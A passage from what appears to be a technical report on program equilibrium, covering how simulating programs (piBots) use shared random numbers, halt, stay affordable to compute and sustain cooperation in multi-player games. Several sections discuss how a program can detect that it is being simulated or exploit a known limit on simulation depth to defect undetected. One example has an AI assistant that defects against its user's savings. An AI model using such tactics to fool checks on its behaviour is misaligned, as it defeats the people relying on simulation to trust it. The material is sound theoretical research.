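Shared numbers also remove the limit of one response that made programs with independent coins so weak. The expected number of responses to a permanent defector is still (n−1)(1−ε), but ε no longer has to be large for the programs to halt. Ten players with ε = 0.05 produce 8.55 responses on average, compared with 6.1 for random targets and 7.0 for the ring. The blind contributions now all come at once. In one game in twenty, everyone else contributes blindly and the defector gets away with it completely, and in the other nineteen, all nine respond. (The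 calculation is the reference's own.)

### Why can't a simulated program tell?

As with the FairBot, a program can't tell from its inputs whether it is being simulated, because a list that has lost its first few entries looks like any other. A program that receives 0.5, 0.1, … can work out that one round comes before its own, but not whether a 0.7 was removed from the front.

With ε = 0.2, the round with T = 1 is real in only a fifth of the games that reach it. In the rest, it is a simulation, and the other programs will respond to what happens in it.

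*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which the players can tell whether they are simulated. Two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma first watch a simulation of themselves playing it, but the simulated agents have nothing to watch. An agent that has watched a simulation therefore knows that its own move is real, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect. Cooperation becomes possible only if the simulated agents might also have watched a simulation.

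The program must also have no other way to detect whether it is being simulated. In another example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns an amount, and Cecile runs the simulations on her own computer. Unless her computer has a security flaw, a program cannot detect which of its runs decides the real donation. Hiding this would be much harder if the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, because Cecile would need a convincing replica of the bank's system for every simulated run.

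### Do the programs always halt?

Cooper and colleagues prove that correlated πBots halt against one another with probability 1, even if each uses a different ε, as long as every ε is above zero. Take the smallest ε, and let D be the number of shared numbers that come before the first one below it. This low number is below every program's ε, so when D is 0, every program acts without simulating anyone. When D is larger, a program may start simulations, each of which receives the sequence with at least one number deleted. No program deletes past the low number, because all of them stop counting there or earlier. D therefore falls by at least one with every call, so no branch can be more than D calls deep. Since D is finite with probability 1 and each program starts a finite number of simulations, the whole tree ends. The proof also assumes that π itself always finishes and that comparing a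 number with ε takes no time.

Suppose the sequence in the example continues 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.04, and A uses ε = 0.2, B uses 0.6 and C uses 0.05. A then looks back on two rounds, B on one and C on three, and no branch is more than three calls deep. But the programs no longer all make their opening moves in the same round. On the sequence that begins 0.1, 0.04, A and B make their opening moves, while C simulates an earlier round first.

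Oesterheld told AXRP that the comparison with a repeated game no longer holds in this case, but that this doesn't immediately ruin everything. Programs that contribute unless somebody has kept a unit would still all contribute, because no simulation ever returns Keep. Policies that depend on the exact round, such as taking turns, could easily lose coordination. Oesterheld described this need for coordination as a disadvantage of the new programs compared with the original πBot.

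What if one player submits a completely different program? Cooper and colleagues show that the group still halts with probability 1 if this outsider meets certain conditions. It may start only finitely many simulations of the others, it must finish once they have finished, and it must not run itself against them. When it runs the others, it has to pass on the shared sequence with at most c numbers deleted from the front, where c is fixed in advance. (A technical condition also rules out special sequences that would come up by chance with probability zero.)

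The outsider may even run the others on the full sequence it received. This doesn't cause an endless loop, because the πBots delete at least one number before they run the outsider. But if the outsider ran itself on the full sequence, it would repeat the same call forever.

The limit c is there because an outsider that could delete as many numbers as it liked could skip every low one. It would always hand over a sequence that began with a high number, and the program that received it would start simulating again. With a fixed c, this eventually fails. Sooner or later the sequence contains c+1 numbers in a row that are below everyone else's ε, and the outsider can't jump over all of them. Any πBot that it runs from inside this stretch acts immediately. If ε = 0.2 and c = 1, two low numbers in a row are needed, which takes 30 numbers on average. If c = 2, it takes 155. (These averages are the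 reference's own, and the simulations can end sooner.)

### Actions that depend on private numbers

The shared sequence coordinates the simulations only if the programs use it for all their random choices. Suppose B keeps its unit whenever the first number on its private list is below 0.3. A and C don't have B's list, so each has to simulate B using its own. If A's first private number is 0.2 and C's is 0.8, B keeps its unit in A's simulation and contributes it in C's. A and C then have different histories, and neither can use its history to predict what B will really do.

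Cooper and colleagues deal with this by running the other programs through a special function, *apply\**. It returns a program's action unless that program has read a private number, in which case it returns a symbol instead (R_B for program B). A and C then both record R_B, so their histories agree again, and π can respond to the symbol by punishing B. In the public goods game, π could count R_B as Keep.

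B gets this symbol even if the private number made no difference to its action. It would be fairer to check whether the action depends on the number, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Passing the private list to another apply\* call doesn't count as reading it, so A can simulate B, find R_B and respond to it without getting a symbol itself. One player's private randomising therefore hides only that player's actions and leaves the rest of the history readable.

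On AXRP, Filan doubted that players would coordinate on punishing private randomising, since a player might naturally think that its private random numbers are no one else's concern. Oesterheld thought this was reasonable and said that private randomising is harmless in some games and needs no punishment there. It is harmful if, for example, a thief privately picks one of 20 resources at random to steal, and the others can stop the theft only by guarding that resource.

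But some choices ought to be private. If a program has to use the shared numbers to choose a password, all the other programs can work it out. Oesterheld's answer was that anyone who used the password to steal would be punished, so the protection depends on how well the punishment deters theft.

### Two related designs

DiGiovanni and Clifton also make the simulations stop together, but with a shared device. They designed their programs for games in which players have private information and can commit to disclosing it if others do the same. Cooper and colleagues translate the design into an ordinary program game. Each program queries the device to decide whether to stop. The device can read the program's depth in the tree of calls, and it coordinates its responses so that all programs stop at the same depth. A program that stops plays its part in an agreed plan. A program that doesn't stop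 simulates each of the others once, follows the plan if they all do, and holds a deviator down to the minimax payoff if one of them doesn't.

One simulation is enough in this design because programs return their probabilities instead of a single action. If a player's program keeps its unit one time in a hundred, a single simulation of it returns 0.01. A correlated πBot gets only one sampled action from each simulated round, and that action would be a contribution 99 times in 100, so it benefits from a longer history. It can also respond in more varied ways than following the plan or punishing, and it needs neither a device that monitors the calls nor programs that reveal their probabilities.

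The *joint simulation device* of Kovarik and colleagues does the simulating in place of the programs, running all of them together and showing each one the result. With a small fixed probability, the device runs no simulation before a round. Otherwise it first runs a copy of the entire procedure, which may run another copy, and so on. The programs receive the list of all earlier rounds and choose their actions. Only the actions chosen in the outermost run affect the payoffs.

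If the device refused whenever it drew a number below 0.2, and it drew 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, it would produce the same two simulated rounds as the example with A, B and C. Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated πBots as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the joint device, and both approaches support a folk theorem. The joint device is simpler to analyse because it gives every program the same simulation. With correlated πBots, each program runs its own simulations, which agree because of the shared sequence and apply\*.

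### Where could the shared numbers come from?

A central party could generate the sequence and give it to every program, as Oesterheld suggested on AXRP. Somebody like Cecile could also run the joint simulation herself. Kovarik and colleagues think cryptographic tools might let the players run it together without her, in a way that nobody learns anything if one player departs from its share of the computation.

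Public sources of random numbers exist, but Filan pointed out that there are many. The programs would have to agree on which one to use and how to turn it into a sequence to compare with ε. Programs that use different sources still halt, but their real moves are no longer coordinated, because each program's simulations match one another but not the other programs' simulations.

Whatever the source, it must not reveal the numbers until all the programs are in. A player who had already seen the sequence could copy its first few entries into a program that keeps its unit only when the sequence it receives begins with them. The πBots always simulate on a shortened sequence, so this program would contribute in their simulations and keep its unit in the real move. (This point and the one about visible seeds below are the reference's own.)

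Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could generate the sequence themselves. Each player picks a random string of k bits, called a seed, and includes it in the program. The programs combine the seeds by XOR, an operation that returns 1 in each position where an odd number of seeds have a 1, and 0 elsewhere. For example, the seeds 1010, 0110 and 0011 combine to give 1111. The programs feed the combined seed into a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. No player can bias the result alone, because every combined seed is equally likely if even one player picks a seed uniformly at random, independently of the rest.

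Cooper and colleagues offer this only as a sketch, and putting the seeds in the code could let a program detect that it is being simulated. Every program can read the others' code, so a simulated program could combine the seeds itself and check whether the sequence it received is missing numbers from the front. The simulating program would have to prevent this, perhaps by showing the simulated program a copy of its own code with a different seed. A referee who collected the seeds separately and kept them hidden from the programs would also solve the problem.

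### The last step

A finite seed has another weakness, which Cooper and colleagues do discuss. Seeds of k bits can produce at most 2^k different sequences, so there is a largest possible T. A program at that largest T can't be in a simulation, because the program simulating it would need an even larger T. It can therefore safely keep its unit.

With long seeds, this would almost never matter. At ε = 0.1, by this report's own estimate, the largest T among 2^128 random sequences would be around 840, and the chance of drawing a seed that reaches it is negligible. A player would also have to search through an enormous number of seeds to find the last step. Cooper and colleagues hope this makes the weakness very hard to exploit in practice, but they leave the question to future work.

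A known limit on the depth of the simulations is more dangerous. Suppose a joint simulation device runs another simulation with probability 0.8 at each of the first three levels, but never runs a fourth. Kovarik and colleagues show that such a device is equivalent to a repeated game with at most four rounds. The real move falls in the first round with probability 0.2, the second with 0.16, the third with 0.128 and the fourth with 0.512. More than half of real moves therefore fall in the fourth round, where the players can be certain that nobody will respond.

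Players then have a reason to keep their unit in the earlier rounds too. In the public goods game, everyone keeps their unit in the fourth round whatever happened before, so keeping it in the third can't make the fourth any worse. Everyone therefore keeps it in the third round as well, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. It also leads players to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated exactly 100 times. Some games avoid this because a single round has several equilibria, and the players can reward or punish one another by choosing among them at the end. The public goods game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone keeps their unit.

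The chance of another simulation doesn't have to be constant. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for every new level and loses patience at some uncertain point. This still corresponds to a repeated game without a known end, provided there is no level at which the overseer is certain to stop.

Any real computer has a limit, but exploiting it brings little immediate gain if the limit is far away. With three players, m = 0.4, ε = 0.1 and at most 50 simulated rounds, a program that keeps its unit only at the limit gains 0.6 in about one game in 200, or 0.003 per game on average. (The calculation is the reference's own.) Even this gain is enough to start the unravelling, but only among players who would rewrite their programs for so little.

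## How does the computing cost grow with the number of programs?

Shared random numbers make every tree of simulations end, but the tree can still be large. A correlated πBot that looks back on T rounds runs all n programs for each of those rounds, and each program it runs does the same for the rounds before its own. In the example with A, B and C, where T was 2, A runs three programs for the opening round and three for the second. Each of the three programs run for the second round runs all three for the opening round again, which adds nine simulations. A's tree therefore contains 15 simulations, although A needs only six actions.

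Including A's own run, there are 16 runs, or 4². In general, the tree contains (n+1)^T runs. This count is this reference's own calculation, based on Cooper and colleagues' algorithm. Raising T by one keeps all the old runs and adds n programs, each with a tree as large as the old one, so the total grows by a factor of n+1. With ten players and ε = 0.05, T averages 19, and a program at T = 19 needs about 6 × 10^19 runs, which would take around 1,900 years at a billion runs per second. More than a third of games have a T at least this large.

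All of these games would still end, but their mean running time is infinite. Each extra round is 0.95 times as likely as the one before but takes 11 times as many runs, so it adds more than ten times as much to the average.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, every program with an ε below 1 has an infinite mean running time. Their proof uses only the fact that the tree at least doubles with each round. The full count gives a stronger result when all n programs use the same ε, with an infinite mean for any ε up to n/(n+1), which is 3/4 for three programs and 10/11 for ten. Programs with such a large ε would rarely simulate anyone.

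### Most of the runs are copies

Nearly all of this work is repetition. A simulated run is fully described by which program it runs and how many numbers are missing from the front of the shared sequence. There are n programs and T possible numbers of deletions, so only nT runs are distinct. *Memoization* stores the result of each distinct run and looks it up when the same run is needed again.

A program with a store starts with the opening round, runs each of the n programs once and records what they do. In the next round, every program needs the opening actions, finds them in the store and only has to apply its policy. The average number of simulations is then

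n(1−ε)/ε,

which is 190 for ten players at ε = 0.05. The simulated programs have to use the same store as the program that runs them, so the store belongs in the function that carries out the simulations. If each simulated program started an empty store of its own, much of the repetition would remain.

Runs also take longer as the history grows. Cooper and colleagues consider policies whose running time on a history of t rounds is at most proportional to (t+1)^k. With memoization, the mean running time grows no faster than 1/ε^(k+1) as ε shrinks, where ε is the smallest value that any program uses. A policy that reads its history once has k = 1, so halving ε roughly quadruples the bound.

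The figures so far are for one player's program. If ten programs run separately, each with its own store, they make 1,900 simulations on average, and the total grows with the square of the number of programs. But all ten need the same simulations, so a common store reduces the total to 190, plus the ten real runs. The joint simulation device of Kovarik and colleagues also avoids this repetition, because it runs each level only once. Cooper and colleagues also have a version of their program for players without shared random numbers. Memoization makes its mean running time finite too, but each program works from a different random sequence, so a common store doesn't reduce the number of simulations.

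Memoization gives the right answer only if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The programs in this model satisfy this condition because all their randomness comes from the lists they receive. A and C have different private lists, but Cooper and colleagues prove that the result of a simulation run through apply\* never depends on the private list, so C can use a result that A stored.

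A real program might read the clock, query a website or draw random numbers from its own hardware. The stored action would then be just one of several possible actions, and two players with separate stores could have different histories. The condition also rules out memoization for the programs that simulate everyone with independent coins, because each simulation gets fresh random numbers and no run is a copy of another.

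The guarantee of a finite mean also assumes that every player submits a πBot. If one player submits a program that takes a minute to run, each of the other nine has to run it 19 times on average at ε = 0.05. A slow program therefore costs its opponents much more time than it costs its owner. (This point is the reference's own.)

### Three schemes compared

The table gives the number of simulations that one program makes with ten players. The last two columns are for m = 0.2, where deterring a defector takes four responses. (The figures are the reference's own.)

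| Scheme | Mean simulations at ε = 0.05 | Dependence on n at fixed ε | ε that sustains contribution at m = 0.2 | Mean simulations at the largest such ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate everyone, independent coins | Infinite, and most runs never halt | Finite only if ε is above (n−2)/(n−1) | None | – |
| Simulate one other at random | 19 | None | Up to 0.122 | 7.2 |
| Shared time steps, with memoization | 190 | Proportional to n | Up to 0.556 | 8 |

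At the same ε, shared time steps take ten times as many simulations as a random chain, but they produce more responses to a permanent defector. A random chain would match their 8.55 responses if the players lowered ε to about 0.006, and it would then average 171 simulations. Whenever the two methods respond equally strongly, shared time steps take n/(n−1) times as many simulations, and the extra ones are those in which a program simulates itself.

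In large groups that share a fixed total return of 2, a program again needs about n simulations on average under either method. With random targets, ε has to shrink roughly as 1/n. With shared time steps, ε can stay at 1/2 for any group size, but each simulated round involves the whole group.

Shared time steps can still be faster, because the ten runs within a round don't depend on one another. Ten processors could do them at once and complete 19 rounds in 19 steps, while the 171 links of the random chain have to finish one after another.

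### Skipping the runs

Oesterheld's clever compiler would save even more computation by skipping the simulations altogether. He suggested it on AXRP after Filan contrasted FairBots with programs that prove things about each other, whose running time doesn't depend on ε.

For two πBots, the compiler would draw the depth of the chain at random, with the same probabilities that the coin flips would give. It would then take the blind action of the program that stops at that depth and pass it through the two policies in turn. In the first example with two FairBots, the chain stopped at a depth of two, where A's program cooperated blindly. B's policy copies that action, and A's policy copies B's. Since copying never changes the action, the answer is Cooperate at every depth, and the compiler can return it without drawing a depth.

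The same shortcut would work for ten correlated πBots that contribute unless someone has kept a unit. All of them contribute in the opening round, so all contribute in every later round, and the 190 simulations become unnecessary. (This extension is the reference's own.)

The compiler has to recognise the programs from their code, much as when comparing texts, but failing to recognise one is much less serious here. If an extra space prevents recognition, the compiler can run the simulations as usual, so the players lose some time but still cooperate. Oesterheld had in mind a compiler that knows a few specific patterns, as ordinary compilers do, rather than one that searches for proofs in general.

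### Would anyone pay to simulate?

Players who have to pay for computing time must also decide whether simulating is worth the price. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this choice for two players, only one of whom can simulate the other. In its main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each earn $25,000. If it defects, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice declines and neither earns anything.

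Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her $7,000. In the equilibrium where she does simulate, Bobble therefore defects 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant. She earns $16,250 on average and Bobble earns $25,000.

Alice simulates five times in six at any price between zero and $20,000, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by defecting more. Lowering the price within that range reduces Bobble's defection rate proportionally. Above $20,000, Alice never simulates.

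Kovařík and colleagues prove that, barring ties between equally good replies, cheap enough simulation makes both players better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, it can hurt both players. For instance, two partners might keep their profits in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the first will refuse to go into business.

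The benefit also depends on what the simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the simulator learns only the probabilities with which a program acts. In a similar trust game, the other player can then submit a program that cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it after simulating it. Her small gain from trusting is less than the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

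In both papers, Alice chooses her best reply after seeing the simulation. A player in a program game instead fixes the reply in advance, so the program can punish a defection even when ignoring it would give a higher payoff. This makes the threat more credible, but the player still has to be willing to submit a program that simulates.

### Leaving it to the others

If simulation is costly, each member of a group has a reason to leave it to the others. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this, so the argument here is this report's own. Suppose ten players submit correlated πBots and pay a small fee for each run. If one player switches to a program that always contributes, the other nine programs' simulations still show only contributions, so those programs keep contributing. The player who switched gets the same payoff and saves the cost of simulating. It is therefore not an equilibrium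 for everyone to simulate, however small the fee, and the same is true of two FairBots.

The group can tolerate a few such free riders. With m = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, six simulating players are enough to deter everyone, including one another, from defecting if the other four contribute unconditionally. But each of the six would rather contribute unconditionally too. If only five simulate, any of them gains by defecting, because the other four produce only 3.8 responses on average. Cooperation is even less stable with random targets, since a single unconditional contributor reduces the response to 3.2.

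More generally, simulating can be worthwhile only if it sometimes reveals a defector. A program that finds one saves at most 1−m by keeping its own unit. If simulating lowers its payoff by 0.008 units per game and m is 0.2, some other program must defect in at least 1% of games for this to be worthwhile. So if simulating lowers payoffs only slightly, a little defection might be enough to keep players simulating, as in Alice's case. This doesn't prove that such an equilibrium exists. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that games in which players are charged for computation need not have a Nash equilibrium, but it also gives conditions under which one exists.

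The players could try to punish free riders by running each program against one that always keeps its unit and checking that it responds. But when every program passes, a player saves money by dropping the check, unless the others test for that too. Paying players to simulate has a similar weakness, since Kovařík and colleagues point out that a paid simulator is still tempted to do less work and keep some of the money. Even a common store gives each player a reason to wait for someone else to fill it.

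The simplest solution is probably to take the choice away from the players. Someone like Cecile could run the joint simulation once, show everyone the result and divide the bill equally. With ten players and ε = 0.05, this would take an average of 200 program runs, including the real ones, so each player would pay for 20.

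## Which outcomes can be equilibria with shared random numbers?

If we ignore the computation required, shared random numbers let programs sustain almost any outcome that could be an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for correlated πBots. For any set of payoffs that is *feasible with correlation* and gives every player strictly more than the minimax payoff, there are policies and a common grounding probability ε that make those payoffs an equilibrium.

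Payoffs are feasible with correlation if the players could get them on average by drawing all their actions from a single lottery. Suppose two players share a machine that only one of them can use at a time. A player gets 2 for using it alone and 0 otherwise. (This example is the report's own.) If they toss one coin to decide whose turn it is, each gets 1 on average. If each tosses a separate coin, half the time they both try to use the machine or both leave it idle, so each averages 0.5. Independent choices can't give both players more than that. Correlated πBots can take turns because they all have the same time step T. For example, player 1 might use the machine when T is even and player 2 when T is odd.

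The other condition requires "strictly more" because a deviator held to the minimax payoff must end up worse off. Outcomes that give players exactly their minimax payoff can be equilibria, as when everyone in the public goods game keeps their unit, but this theorem doesn't cover them. Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers them, but his players have no shared random numbers, so it leaves out outcomes that need a common lottery.

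### The matching repeated game

The proof translates the program game into a repeated game that stops after each round with probability ε. Cooper and colleagues show that a player's average payoff in the program game is ε times the player's average total payoff in the repeated game. This is because only the last round counts toward the payoff in the program game, and the chance that round t is the last is ε times the chance that it is played.

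For example, with ten players, m = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the repeated game lasts 20 rounds on average. Players who always contribute get 2 per round, or an average of 40 in total. Multiplying this total by ε gives 2, which is their payoff in the program game.

The translation works for any program that one player might submit, as long as the other players' programs are all πBots with the same ε and the submitted program halts against them. The program affects the others only through how it acts at each time step after each possible history, which is what a strategy in the repeated game specifies. So if a player can't gain by switching from the agreed strategy to another one in the repeated game, they can't gain by submitting a different program either.

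The repeated game is unusual in that everyone sees the same new random number in each round and players can hide their actions from one another. Hiding an action corresponds to reading a private random number, which apply\* replaces with a symbol. While the agreement holds, the policies treat a hidden action as a deviation, so players gain nothing by hiding.

Hidden actions are useful for punishment, however. Suppose a thief has stolen one of 20 resources and the others want to guard against the next theft. The thief's program can also read the shared numbers, so it could predict the choice of any guard who used them to pick a resource. The guards therefore have to choose with their private numbers. This hides their choices from the history, but by then the history already shows who deviated first.

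### Why deviating doesn't pay

The players agree on a fixed schedule of actions, one for each player in each round, that gives the desired payoffs on average. The schedule involves no private randomness, so any deviation is obvious as soon as it appears in the history. The policies follow the schedule as long as everyone has followed it. Otherwise, they find the first player who deviated and hold that player to the minimax payoff in every later round.

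The order of the actions matters too. In the two-player public goods game with m = 0.6, suppose player 2 always contributes and player 1 contributes three-quarters of the time, which gives player 2 about 1.05 per round on average. If player 1 keeps the unit in every fourth round, player 2 always expects more than the minimax payoff of 1. If player 1 instead contributes for 300 rounds and then keeps for 100, then at ε = 0.01 player 2 would start those 100 rounds expecting only about 0.8 per round, and would rather deviate and accept the punishment. (The figures are the reference's own.) Cooper and colleagues avoid this with a lemma by Maskin and Fudenberg (1991), which shows that for small enough ε, some schedule of actions gives exactly the right average payoffs and keeps every player's expected future payoff close to those averages at every point.

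What remains is to compare one round of gain with many rounds of loss. Let g be the most that a player can gain in the round of the deviation, and let ℓ be the loss in each later round from being punished. After the deviation, the game lasts another (1−ε)/ε rounds on average. Deviating therefore doesn't pay if

ℓ(1−ε)/ε ≥ g, which means ε ≤ ℓ/(g+ℓ).

Since ℓ is positive, a small enough ε always satisfies this.

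In the program game, only one round is real, so the same trade-off is probabilistic. For each game in which a program first deviates in the real round, there are on average (1−ε)/ε games in which it first deviates in an earlier, simulated round. In those games, the other programs are already punishing it when they make their real moves.

### Large groups in the public goods game

In the public goods game, the policies can be very simple: contribute unless someone has kept a unit in an earlier round. (The calculations for this game are the reference's own.) Keeping a unit gains a player 1−m once. Afterwards everybody keeps, so the player gets 1 per round instead of nm and loses nm−1. Substituting these into the general condition gives

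ε ≤ (nm−1)/(m(n−1)),

which is the same as m(n−1)(1−ε) ≥ 1−m, the condition for deterring a permanent defector.

If contributions have a fixed total return, the upper bound on ε does not shrink towards zero as the group grows. When the total return is 2, ε can be as high as 0.75 for three players, 0.556 for ten and 0.505 for 100, and the bound stays above 1/2 for any group size. Programs that simulate one random target would need an ε of about 0.01 with 100 players. A lower total return lowers the bound. If each contribution returns 1.2 in total, the bound falls from 0.25 for three players towards 1/6 for very large groups.

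Punishing forever is simple but harsher than necessary. Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs could instead punish a deviator only until it has lost more than it gained by deviating. With ten players, m = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, one round is enough, because the deviator gains 0.8 and then loses 1 in the next round, which takes place with probability 0.95. If the total return is 2, punishing for two rounds deters defection in a group of any size, provided ε is at most about 0.38.

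### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game in which the obvious punishment doesn't work. Three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. If one or two pirates defect, each defector gets 14 pieces and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get away with the gold. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but two lawyers enforce a split of 9 pieces each, whatever the third pirate does. The table gives the cases that matter here:

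| What happens | Pirate 1 gets | Pirate 2 gets | Pirate 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pirate 1 hires a lawyer and the others cooperate | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Pirate 1 defects and the others cooperate | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Pirate 1 defects and only one other hires a lawyer | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Pirate 1 defects and both others hire a lawyer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pirates 1 and 2 defect, whatever pirate 3 does | 14 | 14 | 0 |

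Defecting in response, as a FairBot would, doesn't hurt pirate 1, who gets 14 anyway. The others have to hire lawyers, and both have to do it in the same game. Shared random numbers make this possible, because both programs see the same history and so respond in the same games. (Without shared numbers, programs that use one another only by running them cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.)

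Cooper and colleagues give explicit policies in which each pirate cooperates if everyone has cooperated in every earlier round, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate who deviates gains at most 4 pieces once and then loses at least 1 in every later round, so cooperation is stable for any ε up to 1/5. At ε = 0.1, a pirate who always defects gets 14 in a tenth of games and 9 in the rest, for an average of 9.5, which is less than the 10 from cooperating. At ε = 0.3, the average would be 10.5, so defecting would be better.

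The same approach solves the game in which player 1 had to punish either player 2 or player 3. Player 1 punishes whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect if anyone has defected before. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but when the others respond, it loses 3 because player 3 defects and another 3 because player 1 punishes it. Player 2 has no net gain from defecting if 6(1−ε) is at least 5, or ε ≤ 1/6. At ε = 0.1, player 2 averages 5.6 by always defecting and 6 by cooperating. Always defecting gave it about 8.2 when player 1 had to guess whom to punish.

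### Bad and unequal equilibria

The theorem shows that many outcomes can be stable, including bad ones. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, since both players can submit programs that always defect. Similarly, all the players in the public goods game can submit programs that always keep their unit.

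Programs that cooperate conditionally can also keep a group at a poor outcome. (The examples in this part are the reference's own.) Ten players with m = 0.2 could agree to contribute in only one round in a hundred, which gives each of them about 1.01 instead of the 2 they would get by always contributing. The policies in the proof punish any departure from the schedule, so they would punish a player who contributed too often.

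The outcome can be worse than if nobody simulated at all. Suppose a player who keeps the unit can also give up 0.1 to take 0.2 away from each of the others, without gaining anything from it. Without simulation, self-interested players would never do this, and each would get 1. But if nine players did it, they could push the tenth down to −0.8. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which everyone does this in half the rounds and gets only about 0.05 on average, because if anyone refuses, the others do it in every later round.

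Other equilibria favor some players over others. In one, four of ten players never contribute and the other six always do. The six get 1.2 each and the four get 2.2 each. None of the six gains by stopping if ε is at most 0.2, because they would all get only 1 once the agreement broke down.

The pirates' payoffs can be even more unequal. Pirates 1 and 2 can leave pirate 3 with nothing whatever he does, so his minimax payoff is zero. In one possible equilibrium, pirates 1 and 2 defect together in nine rounds out of ten, and would defect in every round if pirate 3 resisted. This gives them about 13.6 each and pirate 3 about 1.

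### Which equilibrium would the players choose?

The theorem shows only that each of these outcomes is stable once everyone has submitted suitable programs. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers in this field usually look for good equilibria, meaning those where no other outcome would be better for everyone. But there may be several such equilibria that favor different players, and the players still have to settle on one.

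Under the policies in the proof, correlated πBots need matching schedules, though their text can differ. If nine programs' schedules have everyone contribute in every round and the tenth's lets it skip every fourth round, the nine will punish the tenth forever, even though it was written to cooperate. Oesterheld said that a player who cooperates in slightly the wrong way should still get a good outcome. He was less sure what counts as a reasonable deviation, or how severely to punish a program that defects 5 percent more than it should.

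Duclaux and colleagues use *replicator dynamics* to study which equilibrium a population of programs reaches. In this model, programs with above-average payoffs become more common. In their experiments with the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the population can come to cooperate, and it cooperates more when programs know more about one another. Their programs search for proofs instead of simulating one another, so the results don't carry over directly to groups of πBots.

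In larger groups, a mixed population may have more trouble reaching cooperation. (The calculation is the reference's own.) Suppose the players in each group come at random from a large population in which some submit programs that always keep, and the rest submit πBots that contribute unless someone has kept. A single keeper ends cooperation in a group, so the πBots do well only in groups with no keepers. With a total return of 2 and ε = 0.05, the πBots earn more than the keepers in groups of three if they make up at least 13 percent of the population. They need 70 percent in groups of ten and 97 percent in groups of 100. Below these shares, the πBots would become rarer, although full contribution is an equilibrium in all three cases. A policy that tolerated a few keepers would make cooperation easier to reach, but players could then keep their units without being punished.

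### Players who deviate together

A program equilibrium also has to withstand deviations by only one player at a time. Full cooperation among the pirates is an equilibrium, but if pirates 1 and 2 agreed to switch to programs that always defect, they would each get 14 instead of 10, whatever program pirate 3 submitted.

Players 2 and 3 have a similar opportunity in the game with targeted punishment. If both always defect, they get 16 between them instead of 12. Player 1 can only move money from one to the other, so the punishment can't reduce their total, and they could agree on a way to share the gain.

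The public goods game is less vulnerable to this. If k players always keep their units, the others contribute only in the opening round, so each of the k players gets 1 + εm(n−k) on average. This amount falls as k rises, so when ε is small enough to deter one permanent defector, each member of a group that always keeps its units does even worse than the lone defector would.

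## Which outcomes are lost without shared random numbers?

Without shared random numbers, players can't take turns using a machine that serves one person at a time, as correlated πBots can. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs have the same limitation. But programs that simulate one another also lose some outcomes that need no lottery, such as full cooperation among the three pirates.

To study this case, Cooper and colleagues define the *uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot*. It follows the same steps as the correlated version, but each program has only a private list of random numbers. Each program reads its time step T from its own list and runs all the programs on shortened copies of that list.

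When A's program simulates the others, they all use A's list of random numbers, so the simulated rounds form a consistent history. B's and C's programs use their own lists and simulate different histories, and the real moves depend on all three lists.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and B always keeps its unit in the public goods game. A's list begins with 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, so A looks back on two rounds, sees B keep its unit, and keeps its own. C's list begins with 0.05, so C contributes without simulating anyone. A and C would respond to B in the same games if they shared a sequence, but with separate lists each responds with probability 1−ε, independently of the other.

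These programs still halt against one another with probability 1, and memoization still works, so the main loss is that some outcomes are no longer stable.

### How a pirate can profit

Each pirate gets 10 gold pieces if all three cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers in the same game, which reduces it to 9. With private lists of random numbers, the other two can still deter a pirate who always defects. At ε = 0.1, each hires a lawyer with probability 0.9, so both do with probability 0.81, and the defector averages 9.95 by this report's calculation. But a pirate who defects only some of the time can average more than 10.

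Cooper and colleagues give pirate 1 a program that finds the first number below ε on its list, as a πBot does, and then reads the next number. The program defects if that next number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and pirate 2's list begins 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.62. Pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1's on the shortened lists 0.1, 0.62 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.62. The first low number in both lists is 0.1, and the number after it is 0.62, so pirate 1 defects in both rounds. If that number were 0.8 instead, pirate 1 would cooperate in both. A πBot never deletes past the first low number, so pirate 1 either defects in every round of a simulated history or in none.

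Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each see a defection in at most three-quarters of games. Pirate 1's real move depends on pirate 1's own list, so it is unrelated to what the other two have seen.

To be as generous as possible to the others, suppose they always have at least one round to look back on. If they respond by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 averages 10.75:

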